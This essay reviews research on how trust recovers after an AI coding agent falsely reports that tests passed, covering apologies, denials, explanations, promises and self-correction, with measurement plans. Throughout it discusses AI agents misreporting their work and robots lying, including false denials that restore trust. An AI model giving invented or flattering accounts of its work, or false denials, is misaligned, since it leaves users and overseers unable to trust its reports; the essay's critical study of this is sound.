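A more recent experiment gives more reason for optimism about learning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the truth after each round. In one version, the AI was overconfident throughout, typically stating about 50% confidence when it was wrong and 88% when it was right. Participants believed 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. In those last ten rounds, they believed 92% of its right answers. These final rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.3.

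Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly a person responds to differences in confidence. With the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so when the AI stated 50% confidence, people's estimate of its chance of being right fell from about 65% to about 13%. Over the same rounds, w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. People trusted the AI less overall and got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, which is what a team should hope for after a false report.

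This AI's bias was constant, which may have made it easier to learn than a brief run of errors. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. Users would face the same difficulty with an agent whose false reports sound the most certain. They also rarely find out after every report whether it was true, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

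### Fifty reports, before and after

These measures can disagree. Suppose a developer reads 50 reports before she discovers a falsehood, 50 just after and 50 a month later. Each set contains 40 accurate reports and 10 false ones, so the agent has not improved.

| | Before discovery | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (0–10) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Accurate reports accepted | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
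| False reports accepted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Under-reliance | 2/40 = 5% | 20/40 = 50% | 2/40 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 9/10 = 90% | 2/10 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Right decisions | 39 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

A month after the discovery, the developer accepts eight of the ten false reports, only one fewer than at the start, although the trust rating suggests a complete recovery. She makes 40 right decisions, as many as she would have made by accepting all 50 reports unread.

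Imagine a colleague who has learned to recognise the agent's unsupported claims. A month later, he accepts 38 accurate reports, as the developer did, but only two false ones, so he makes 46 right decisions. He too might rate his trust at 8 because he now knows when he can use the agent safely, so we couldn't tell him and the developer apart by their ratings.

The total number of reports accepted is little better as a guide. The developer accepts 47 reports before the discovery, 22 just after it and 46 a month later. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell different situations apart. The difference between the share of accurate reports she accepts and the share of false reports she accepts is a rough measure of how well she tells them apart. It is 5 percentage points before the discovery, 30 just after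 and 15 a month later. The last difference is larger than the first only because she rejected one more false report, which could easily be luck.

She made the fewest right decisions just after the discovery, but that count treats all mistakes as equal. If redoing an accurate report counts as 1 and accepting a false one counts as 10, her mistakes add up to 92 before the discovery, 40 just after and 82 a month later. By that measure, she did best just after the discovery, when she was most suspicious.

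In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a real robot that assists with bathing. Their ratings fell when it began making errors, then returned almost to their original level while the errors continued.

### A minimal measurement plan

A team can detect this kind of false recovery by taking the same measurements at three points.

1. **Baseline.** Nobody can schedule a discovery, so the team has to collect this routinely. Every few weeks, it asks users to rate the agent's work and its reports separately, and to predict how the agent will do on a few tasks. It also records which reports they accept, check, reject or redo. If there is no baseline, logs may reveal past behaviour, but asking people to remember their earlier trust is unreliable.
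2. **First tasks after the discovery.** The team repeats the questions before anyone apologises or explains, so that it can separate the effect of the discovery from the effect of the repair. It then follows the user's next 10 to 20 reports and verifies each one independently, including those the user accepts.
3. **Later check.** After about a month, the team repeats everything on similar tasks. It also measures the agent's accuracy again, because a return to high acceptance is reasonable if the reports have improved.

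Ten false reports are too few to estimate a user's rate of over-reliance precisely. If she accepts eight of them, her true rate could plausibly lie between 44% and 97%. The team can add planted false reports in a practice copy of the project, where accepting one does no damage, or combine results from several users. It should also measure reliance among some users who never discovered a falsehood, since reliance may change with experience anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that few experiments track reliance over time, so published studies can't yet provide that comparison.

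## Finding out whether users see a mistake or a lie

Measurements can show how far trust and reliance fell after a discovery, but not what the user thinks happened. The shipping developer might conclude that the agent lost track of its own commands, which would be a competence violation, or that it reports whatever will please her, which would be an integrity violation.

Her conclusion affects what she expects next. If the agent loses track of its commands, it should sometimes make mistakes that make it look worse, such as forgetting tests it did run. If it says whatever will please her, it will be wrong mainly when the truth is unwelcome, which is when she most needs accurate reports. How she interprets what happened can therefore matter more than the harm it did. In her case it did no harm, since all 48 tests passed.

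### The same explosion, explained two ways

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) kept the outcome constant and changed only the reason given for it. They sent 44 students on two simulated scouting missions behind a guide whose job was to detect explosives. The guide was a character in a game-like environment, human for half the students and a robot for the other half. On each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no damage. On one mission the guide then said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because time was short.

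Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence and integrity. The explosion lowered all three ratings. The sensor explanation raised benevolence from 3.1 to 3.8, its original level, and integrity from 3.0 to 3.8. After the guide said it had chosen the risky route, benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7, and integrity hardly changed. Ability partly recovered after either explanation. Students judged the robot and the human similarly, although with only 22 people per guide the study could have missed a modest difference.

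The guide that chose the faster route was open about it, so the experiment compares a mistake with a decision rather than a lie. When the guide gave the sensor explanation, it also admitted that it had advised the student wrongly, so the explanation may have worked partly as an apology. Still, the students' only evidence about the cause was what the guide told them, and that was enough to change their view of its character. A coding agent that invented a test run could benefit in the same way by blaming a faulty tool, even if the tool had worked.

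Other studies support the distinction. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that a robot's integrity violations did more damage to moral trust, while its competence violations affected trust in its performance. Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray (2008), in *Beyond Belief*, cite work on trust between people by Elangovan and colleagues, in which breaches that looked wilful eroded trust more than those that looked like inability. These studies don't show that the perceived cause always matters more than the damage. An agent that deletes a company's customer records will presumably lose trust however innocent the cause.

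### Two bad rounds, with and without a lie

The best evidence on how long the difference lasts comes from a game played for money. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, recruited 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, to play seven rounds with a partner they took to be another participant. In each round the player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. A player who passed could end up with nothing or, if the partner split the money evenly, with $9. Schweitzer and colleagues measured trust by whether players passed the money.

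Every partner followed the same script, returning nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Players learned the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money. Only the partner's written messages differed. Before each of the first two rounds, half the players received a false assurance that the partner would return $12, and the other half received no message. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither. This made eight groups of 30 to 39 people.

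The false assurances worked at first, as among players who received no later message, those given assurances were 35 percentage points more likely to pass in round 2. The table shows estimated differences in the probability of passing, in percentage points, after the partner began to play fairly. The last row combines two of the published estimates.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
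|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the false assurances, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Effect of a promise, without false assurances | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Effect of a promise, after false assurances | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

In round 3 the lie appeared to have had no effect on trust, because players in both groups had just seen two rounds of bad behaviour and were equally wary. As the fair returns came in, players who had seen only bad behaviour went back to passing, while many who had also heard false assurances held back. A researcher who measured trust only straight after the discovery would have missed the effect of the lie.

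Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment gives good evidence that a lie slows the recovery of trust, but much weaker evidence for their conclusion that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Their earnings estimates imply that, with no later message, about 89% of players would eventually pass if the partner had not lied and about 52% if he had. However, players saw only four fair returns before the experimenters announced the last round, and the long-run figures extend a fitted curve beyond them. The estimated 37-point difference also has a standard error of 17 points.

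The promise was also less effective after a lie. Without false assurances, it raised the probability of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points, though this advantage faded as silent partners showed through their actions that they could be trusted. After false assurances, the same promise added only about 7 points. The apology had no detectable lasting effect in either case. It expressed regret for taking so much money but did not mention the assurances, so the experiment can't show how players would have responded to an apology for lying.

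At the end, players rated their partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability on a scale of 1 to 7. When the partner had given no false assurances, a promise raised the average rating from 3.48 to 4.77 but did not change the long-run estimate of passing. A kept promise could therefore improve a partner's reputation without making people more willing to rely on him. After false assurances, a promise raised the average only from 2.21 to 2.65.

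The game is an imperfect guide to coding agents. The assurances were about what the partner would do next, whereas a work report is about what the agent has already done. The players also had no history with their partner. Most importantly, they saw their partner's fair behaviour even when they kept their money, which Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge favours recovery. A developer who stops giving an agent work doesn't see the accurate reports it would have produced, so her trust has less chance to recover.

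### An apology that leaves out the deception

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied what a machine should say after a deliberate falsehood. Participants in a driving simulation were rushing a friend to hospital when a robotic assistant warned them of police ahead. There were no police. When the deception came out, the assistant gave one of five responses:

- It said only that it was sorry.
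- It apologised for deceiving the driver.
- It apologised for the deception in emotional terms and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologised and explained that it had deceived the driver to prevent reckless driving.
- It offered no apology at all.

The bare "I'm sorry" repaired trust better than the apologies that admitted deception, likely because people expect false information from a machine to be a malfunction. When an apology doesn't mention deception, the driver can keep assuming that a sensor was faulty and forgive the error. This fits what Kox and colleagues found when their guide blamed its sensor.

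A company that wants to repair trust honestly can't choose among the five responses by trust ratings alone, because the highest-rated one left users with a false belief about what had happened. Those users would expect the next warning to be as reliable as the sensor, but its reliability would depend on whether the assistant had another reason to mislead them.

Only drivers who received the admission of deception learned that the falsehood was deliberate. That information, rather than the wording, must account for some of the difference in trust, so the result doesn't show that admitting deception is a poor way to apologise. Lower trust may have been the more accurate response, in which case the vague apology kept trust higher only because drivers didn't know they had been lied to. A fairer test would be to tell all drivers that the assistant had lied and then compare apologies.

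The false warning was also a lie told for the driver's good. Rogers (2024) describes the subject of his dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, as robots that lie to benefit others. A developer gains nothing from an invented test result, so if she thinks the agent invented it deliberately, she has less reason to forgive it than the driver had.

### What users already believe about minds and character

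People can interpret the same event differently depending on what they already believed, including whether they thought a robot has a mind. In an experiment in Esterwood's simulated warehouse, 400 participants first rated how capable the robot was of having feelings, and how capable it was of planning and acting on goals. In most groups, the robot then picked three wrong boxes, and after each one it apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent. In another group, the robot made no errors.

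Apologies and denials repaired more trust among people who believed the robot had feelings, but promises did not. Believing the robot had goals made no detectable difference to how well any of the responses worked, which is surprising because a promise seems to need a speaker with intentions. The experimenters measured these beliefs but did not change them, so people who see feelings in a robot may be more receptive to apologies in general. The robot's errors were also clearly mistakes with boxes, and beliefs about its goals might matter more when people are deciding whether it lied.

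A company could try to make its agent's apologies more effective by making the agent seem to have feelings. If the agent has none, the apology would be another false self-description, and people may object to it. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each judged one of three kinds of deception by a robot: lying about the outside world, hiding a capacity it has, or suggesting a capacity or inner state it lacks. They rated hiding a capacity as the most deceptive. They also tended to disapprove of the faked inner state, but generally approved of the lie about the outside world.

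Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that people who think moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and trustworthy behaviour than people who think it is fixed. A short message was enough to induce either belief.

People who believe in fixed traits do not always react more harshly to deception. In a 2008 experiment by Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray, 94 business students negotiated over a property in pairs. Each student first read an essay arguing either that negotiating ability is fixed or that it can change. The buyers planned to build a hotel on the property and were told not to reveal this. When sellers who had read that ability can change learned of the hotel, their rating of the buyer's integrity fell from 4.48 to 3.04 on a seven-point scale. Among sellers who had read that ability is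 fixed, the rating fell from 3.99 to 3.79, which could be chance. When the sellers then learned about the buyers' instructions, trust rose in the first group and stayed the same in the second.

The two findings are consistent, though one concerns beliefs about character and the other beliefs about negotiating skill. Someone who thinks people don't change has less reason to revise a first impression, good or bad. A user who thinks this way might keep trusting an agent after one false report but, once she had decided it was dishonest, refuse to reconsider.

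Users who believe that an AI agent has not changed since its false report may be right. A person who apologises may have resolved to act differently, but an agent's apology does not alter the model that produced the report, and the model may behave the same way in the next session. A new version, a change to its instructions or a tool that records test results could make another false report less likely. Persuading users that agents can change would therefore be a poor way to repair trust unless this agent had changed.

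### Can an AI's false report be a lie?

If an AI cannot lie, the developer's question has only one sensible answer. The argument has five steps:

1. To lie, a speaker must believe that what she says is false and, on most accounts, intend to deceive.
2. An AI agent has no beliefs or intentions.
3. So an agent's false report is never a lie.
4. Integrity is at stake only where a speaker could be dishonest or disregard a principle.
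5. So every false report is a failure of ability, and repair should treat it as one.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, says that in a typical lie the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Earlier experiments found that the speaker's belief matters most to people's judgements, and whether the statement is actually false matters least. So in the shipping case, the agent's report that "all 48 tests pass" could still resemble a lie, even though it turned out to be true, if the agent had some record that it had run no tests.

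The second step is harder to defend. Kox and colleagues accept it because, they argue, an AI agent's choices result from its programming and reflect its developers' preferences. Kneer replies that a machine can hold information, represent a statement as true or false, and have goals. He thinks this may be enough for a limited form of untruthfulness, even if "belief" is too strong a word for what the machine has. A log can sometimes provide relevant evidence. If the agent received a message that six tests had failed and then reported that all had passed, it had the correct information when it wrote the report. If it never received a result, it may have filled in the missing result itself. Neither log would prove that the agent intended to deceive.

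Ordinary people seem willing to call a robot a liar. Kneer gave 333 people a story about a hotel receptionist, described as either a human or an advanced robot. The receptionist thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that the manager is out. When the statement was false, 92% judged that the receptionist had lied, whether human or robot. When the statement was true because the manager had left without the receptionist's knowledge, 75% thought the human had lied and 64% thought the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. People also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

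Readers in Kneer's experiment learned from the story what the robot thought, but a developer looking at an empty test log has to infer what the agent thought. The experiment shows that people will apply the word "lie" to a machine once they accept that it knew better, but leaves open how often they would conclude that from an agent's behaviour.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the last two, because users can respond to a pattern of behaviour without any theory of the agent's mind. In AgentSWE, every unsupported report claimed completion. A user who notices that an agent's errors tend to overstate its success has the same practical reason for caution as she would with a colleague who exaggerates. The players in the money game could likewise have discounted the partner's promise because his last two messages were false, without deciding whether he was greedy or confused.

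If an agent's choices reflect its developers' preferences, as Kox and colleagues hold, users may also blame the company, either for training the agent to sound successful or for releasing it without checking its reports. In the study of robot deception, people who read about a robot that hid a capacity often thought others were involved in the deception. Users can therefore doubt the company's integrity even if the agent has no integrity of its own.

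The argument is still a useful warning about what people infer from the word "lie". A person who invents a test result has probably decided that deceiving colleagues is acceptable, so it makes sense to doubt her other statements. But an agent that invents test results might still report its file edits accurately, because the two kinds of report may depend on different parts of its training and tools. A developer who treats the agent as a dishonest person could reject reports that she has no evidence against.

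### Repair when nobody knows the intent

Often the cause will remain unknown, as it did in many of the cases that Tang and colleagues analysed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants could not tell error from instructed deception. A statement that blames a glitch would then claim too much, as would a confession of lying. The shipping agent, or its maker, could instead write:

> The agent reported that all 48 tests passed, but the log contains no test run. We do not yet know why this happened, and it could happen again.

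This statement might restore less trust than a bare apology, but it gives the developer an accurate reason to check the next claim about tests, without offering a diagnosis that nobody has made.

The team can also choose a remedy that works whether the user sees a mistake or a lie. If the test server sends its results directly to the developer, she no longer depends on the agent's account of them, which protects her both from an agent that loses track of commands and from one that invents results. A promise to report accurately wouldn't protect her from either, and judging by the money game, she would probably give it little weight.

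Until the team knows more, it is safer to assume that the agent will make the same kind of false report again. If that assumption is wrong, the developer does some unnecessary checking, but if the team wrongly dismisses a persistent tendency as a glitch, she may accept the next invented test run. She can limit the extra work by checking only claims about tests more closely, unless other claims also turn out to be false.

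Repeated trials can narrow down the cause. The team could give the agent copies of the project in which the tests pass, fail or cannot run, and compare its reports with the logs. If the agent sometimes reports passes as failures and sometimes failures as passes, that would suggest poor record-keeping. If it reports passes accurately but reports failures as passes, its reports are biased towards success. The team would then know which reports to distrust, even if it still couldn't tell whether the agent meant to deceive.

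### Questions that reveal a user's reading

Kneer asked participants whether the receptionist had lied, had intended to deceive the guest, and had actually deceived the guest. He also asked whether the statement was true and how much blame the receptionist deserved. These questions suit a story that supplies the facts. For a real false report, a team also needs to learn what the user thinks the agent knew and what she expects it to do next. The questions below adapt Kneer's approach to the shipping case. They are untested, and the answers can suggest but not establish whether the user sees a mistake or a lie.

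| Question | Answer that suggests a mistake | Answer that suggests dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you think the agent reported a test run? | It confused this session with another | It wanted the work to look finished |
| Did it have information showing that the report was wrong? | No | Yes |
| What would it have reported if the tests had failed? | Hard to predict | That they passed |
| Would a more capable agent have made the same claim? | Probably not | Yes, and more convincingly |
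| Which of its other claims do you now doubt? | Claims about which commands it ran | Any claim that makes its work look good |

The open question should come first, because words such as "lie" and "error" could suggest an interpretation to the user. A direct question about whether the agent lied should come at the end, with "I can't tell" among the answers. The team can also ask how much blame, from 1 to 7, the agent and the company that makes it each deserve. Someone who gives the agent 1 and the company 7 may regard the agent's report as an integrity violation even though she thinks software can't lie.

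A user's answers will sometimes conflict. A developer might say that the agent made an honest mistake, but also that it would have reported a pass whatever the tests showed. The second answer deserves more attention than the words "honest mistake" because it concerns the reports she will have to judge in the future.

The team should ask these questions before anyone apologises or explains, and again afterwards. Suppose the developer first says she can't tell why the agent falsely reported a test run. After an apology that gives no new evidence about the cause, she says it was a glitch. Her trust may have risen because of a belief that nobody has shown to be true.

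## Choosing between apology, denial, explanation and promise

The shipping agent could apologise to the user for reporting a test run that never happened, deny it, explain it or promise to run the tests next time. Most experiments on these statements compare how much trust each one restores. Their results don't settle what an agent should say, because some of the statements that worked best were untrue.

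### Apology and denial in a job interview

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 business students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter confronted the candidate with an accusation from her last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In half of the videos she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in the other half of understating the income on purpose. The candidate either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

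An apology confirms guilt but offers the prospect of better behaviour, while a denial rejects guilt but offers no such prospect. Kim and colleagues expected people to weigh these effects differently for failures of competence and failures of integrity. Most people believe that a skilled accountant can make a bad mistake, so admitting one does little to change their view of her skill. They also believe that honest people don't cheat, so they treat a single admitted fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty. Good behaviour afterwards does little to change that judgement, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

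The results fitted this account. On a seven-point scale, students' willingness to hire a candidate accused of ignorance averaged 4.56 after an apology and 4.22 after a denial. For a candidate accused of fraud, it averaged 3.57 after an apology and 4.45 after a denial. The gap was wider when students rated the integrity of the candidate accused of fraud, which averaged 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial.

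Neither response undid all the damage. Even after the denial, willingness to hire was below the 4.84 measured before the accusation of fraud in a pilot study with other students. In that pilot, it fell to 2.00 right after the accusation.

The students in this experiment never learned whether the accusation was true, so the results don't support an AI company policy of apologising when users see a mistake and denying everything when they see a lie.

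### When a log disproves the denial

Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 444 students. This time, after the interview, the students read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated the candidate and found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows their average ratings.

| Accusation and ruling | Willingness to hire: apology | Willingness to hire: denial | Integrity: apology | Integrity: denial |
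|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Fraud, guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Fraud, innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 | 3.39 | 5.30 |

A candidate who lied by denying a gap in her knowledge, and was later found out, received an integrity rating of 2.62, almost the same as a candidate who had confessed to fraud. An agent could similarly make a mistake look like dishonesty. If the shipping developer thinks the agent lost track of its commands, but the agent falsely insists that it ran the tests, she has two false reports and more reason to suspect that it is lying.

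Denial also made students much less willing to hire a guilty candidate accused of fraud, though it did not lower her integrity rating, which was already near the bottom of the scale. Kim and colleagues warn that falsely denying fraud carried so small a penalty on most of their measures that guilty people may still be tempted to try it. A company that asked users only how honest its agent seemed could conclude that false denials do no harm.

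Users usually have proof that an agent misdescribed itself or its work before the agent responds. The students heard the candidate's denial before they read the ruling, so they could give her the benefit of the doubt for a few minutes. The developer, however, is already looking at an empty test log when the agent replies. A denial works by creating doubt about guilt, and the log leaves little room for doubt. Even if the denial worked, the agent would be misdescribing itself again.

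The two rows about innocent candidates matter for agents too, because users sometimes make mistaken accusations. The developer, for example, might be looking at the log of the wrong session. In the experiment, an innocent candidate who had apologised for fraud did much worse than one who had denied it. Current chatbots accept responsibility for almost anything that displeases a user, according to Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, whose experiment on chatbot apologies appears below. An agent should check the record before it apologises, and if the record supports its original claim, it should say so and show the user where to look.

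### Saying neither

An accused party can also decline to answer. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) call this reticence, meaning a statement that one cannot or will not confirm or deny an accusation. They showed 102 graduate students the same kind of job interview, but added a third version in which the candidate refused to confirm or deny the accusation and said the details should stay between her and her former firm.

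Refusing to comment was rarely a good compromise. Willingness to hire the candidate averaged 4.38 when she gave the better response to the accusation she faced, 3.60 when she refused to comment and 3.48 when she gave the worse response. Refusing to comment helped somewhat with perceived integrity, which averaged 3.88, compared with 4.70 for the better response and 3.18 for the worse.

Ferrin and colleagues explain this with research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a statement as they take it in and reject it only if they later have a reason and the opportunity. Someone who hears an accusation has therefore already half accepted it, and reticence gives her no reason to change her mind or to expect anything to improve.

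In a second experiment, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about a chief executive who persuaded his staff to take a pay cut by pledging to give up some of his shares, but received the shares anyway. When an article said he had not known that his contract prevented the shares from being cancelled, students' willingness to depend on him averaged 3.70 after an apology, 3.43 after a denial and 3.03 after he cited legal reasons for saying nothing. When it said he had known, the averages were 2.39, 2.83 and 2.82, respectively.

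An agent would probably show reticence by running the tests, reporting the new result and never mentioning its earlier false report. The developer would then have to work out for herself whether the agent's other claims were sound. Saying "we do not yet know why this happened" differs from reticence because it admits the false report and leaves only the cause open.

### A robot that broke its promise

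*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested apology and denial after people saw a robot break a promise. Each of 82 participants played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a weapon that freezes the other player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it. With some participants, it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, to suggest a competence violation; with others, it celebrated, to suggest an integrity violation. After the round, it either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pressed the button.

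In the next round, the players could freeze Echo. This was a poor choice, since it earned them only 58 points on average, while the alternative weapon earned them about 90.

| What Echo did | Players who froze Echo in the next round |
|---|---|
| Blamed the wrong button, then apologised | 14% |
| Blamed the wrong button, then denied it | 29% |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 30% |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 60% |

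Many of the players who froze Echo at this first opportunity said they wanted to retaliate, and they were willing to lose points to do it. A developer might similarly throw away correct code because she is angry about the report that came with it. The players' anger seems to have passed quickly. At later opportunities, how Echo had explained the attack no longer made a clear difference.

The questionnaire at the end gave different results. After an apparent accident, players trusted Echo more if it had apologised (3.54 out of 7) than if it had denied everything (2.73). After an apparently deliberate attack, trust was slightly higher with a denial, as Kim and colleagues would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After the apparently deliberate attack, players were also more convinced that Echo had lied if it apologised (6.50) than if it denied everything (5.05), probably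 because the apology explicitly mentioned the broken promise. Similarly, in the driving experiment by Rogers and colleagues, an apology that admitted deception repaired less trust than a bare "I'm sorry".

The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the retaliation. A trust rating might also miss the discomfort that denial causes. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's study, a robot's denials made people more uncomfortable than its apologies or offers of compensation, whether the violation concerned competence or integrity.

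### Explanations from chatbots

An explanation is supposed to restore trust by making the error seem understandable, or limited to certain conditions.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had 162 people read short conversations in which a user, Alice, catches a chatbot in an error. The chatbot gives her the wrong time for a reservation, suggests nursing or teaching as careers because of her sex, or cites a paper that doesn't exist. Participants then saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology added a cause, and the empathic one described the harm to Alice. All ended with the same corrected answer.

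Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall and the rote one least. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued knowing what had gone wrong. For the sexist career advice, however, participants preferred the empathic apology, partly because the explanatory one blamed the training data, which some saw as an excuse.

The invented citation is the closest of the three to an invented test run, and participants had no clear favourite among the apologies for it. The explanatory version was slightly ahead, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. In their comments, about 20% of participants said their future trust would depend on how the chatbot performed, 18% said they had lost trust in it and 15% said they would use it differently. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no familiar model for this situation because a person rarely invents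 sources and then freely apologises when caught.

The wording of the explanation may also have been to blame. The chatbot said it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, and then offered Alice a second citation. If the explanation was true, she had just as much reason to doubt the new citation as the old one. In the script, Alice thanked the chatbot and said the new one sounded right.

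The experiment measured which apology people liked when they answered on behalf of a fictional character. It had no version without an apology, so it can't show that any apology restored trust. People who most wanted to understand and predict chatbots were more likely to choose explanations, which suggests that developers might like explanations too.

Konopka and Wiesche measured 261 participants' trust after a simulated failure in a conversational AI system. According to TU Dortmund, human-like repair, such as apologies and follow-up questions, restored trust about as well as technical explanations of the system's output. If that holds for agents, a company loses little trust by choosing the more informative statement.

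### Four messages after a failed delivery

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of repair statement in a simulated hospital. For each of 60 medicine deliveries, participants either sent a robot on its own or steered one to the room themselves. Robots working alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed the room information or an absent recipient.

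The researchers used a statistical model that treats each person's trust as either high or low and infers which it is from her choices. The table shows the model's estimates of how trust would change after each event.

| Event | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
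| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial was the best way to keep trust, but it did not help regain trust once lost. A long explanation was the best statement for regaining trust, though one successful delivery was about twice as effective. These estimates come from only 16 people, so the ranking of the statements could well change in a larger study.

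Denial worked much better here than it did for Echo, most likely because nobody in the hospital could check whether the room information had been wrong, whereas Echo's opponents had just watched it fire. Kim and colleagues also found that denial worked better when an accusation stayed unproved than when a ruling confirmed it. As with the delivery robot, users who can't see an agent's logs can't check its denials, which gives its maker a reason to keep the logs hidden.

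The long explanations are also hard to interpret because they contained more than a cause. One said that a smudge on the camera had confused the robot, that a staff member had cleaned the lens and that the mistake wouldn't happen again. Participants may have responded to the news of a repair, yet the robots' delivery success rate stayed at 75% throughout.

A bigger problem with judging these messages by trust is that the ones that kept trust high also kept people choosing the lower-scoring option. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100 and a manual delivery earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half of what a manual delivery earned. Sending the robot saved the effort of steering it, but on points alone, the participants with low trust had the better judgement.

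### Promises, and when to make them

The effect of a promise is hard to isolate because many of the apologies in these experiments include one. Kim's job candidate and Echo both said that it wouldn't happen again. When Schweitzer and colleagues separated the two in their money game, the promise accounted for most of the trust repair, though it was far less effective after a lie.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, also tested apologies and promises separately, and varied when a robot made them. Participants followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot took most of them on a pointless detour. A fire alarm then went off, and everyone had 30 seconds to get out by following the robot or finding their own way. The analysis covered 319 people.

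Without any repair statement, 71% followed a robot that had taken the direct route and 24% followed one that had taken the detour. An apology or promise made on arrival at the meeting room did not reliably change this. The same statements made during the emergency raised the share who followed the detour robot to about the level for the direct-route robot. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" is weak because there may be no next time, while a promise about "this time" concerns a decision the person is facing.

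Another statement regained people's reliance during the emergency, but it was false. The robot said "This exit is closer", although its exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants followed it without checking. A user of a misreporting agent most needs to avoid relying on it again because of a false claim.

Any message might have a smaller effect in practice. Robinette and colleagues excluded the 29% of participants who failed a question about what the robot had said, but real users overlook messages too.

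In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) found instead that early admissions of mistakes tended to work better than late ones. Their participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a large language model. They trusted the assistant more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust.

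The tasks may explain the difference. Someone building a car has to decide whether to follow the next instruction almost as soon as the last one fails, so an early admission comes just before a decision. In the simulated office, people had nothing to decide until the alarm went off. If this is right, both results support attempting trust repair when the user is about to rely on the agent again. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

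A developer needs to hear about a false report immediately, since she may be about to merge the code. The agent can admit the falsehood then, mention it again when it next makes a claim about tests, and point to the log entry for the new run.

### Agents that correct themselves

All of these statements come after the user has noticed a problem. An agent could instead find its own error first.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew for about 15 minutes. Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert. The reported tests cover 102 people.

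| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but Drew seemed more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the other two groups, a few people became suspicious of Drew's earlier friendliness, and one thought it had been a cover for lying.

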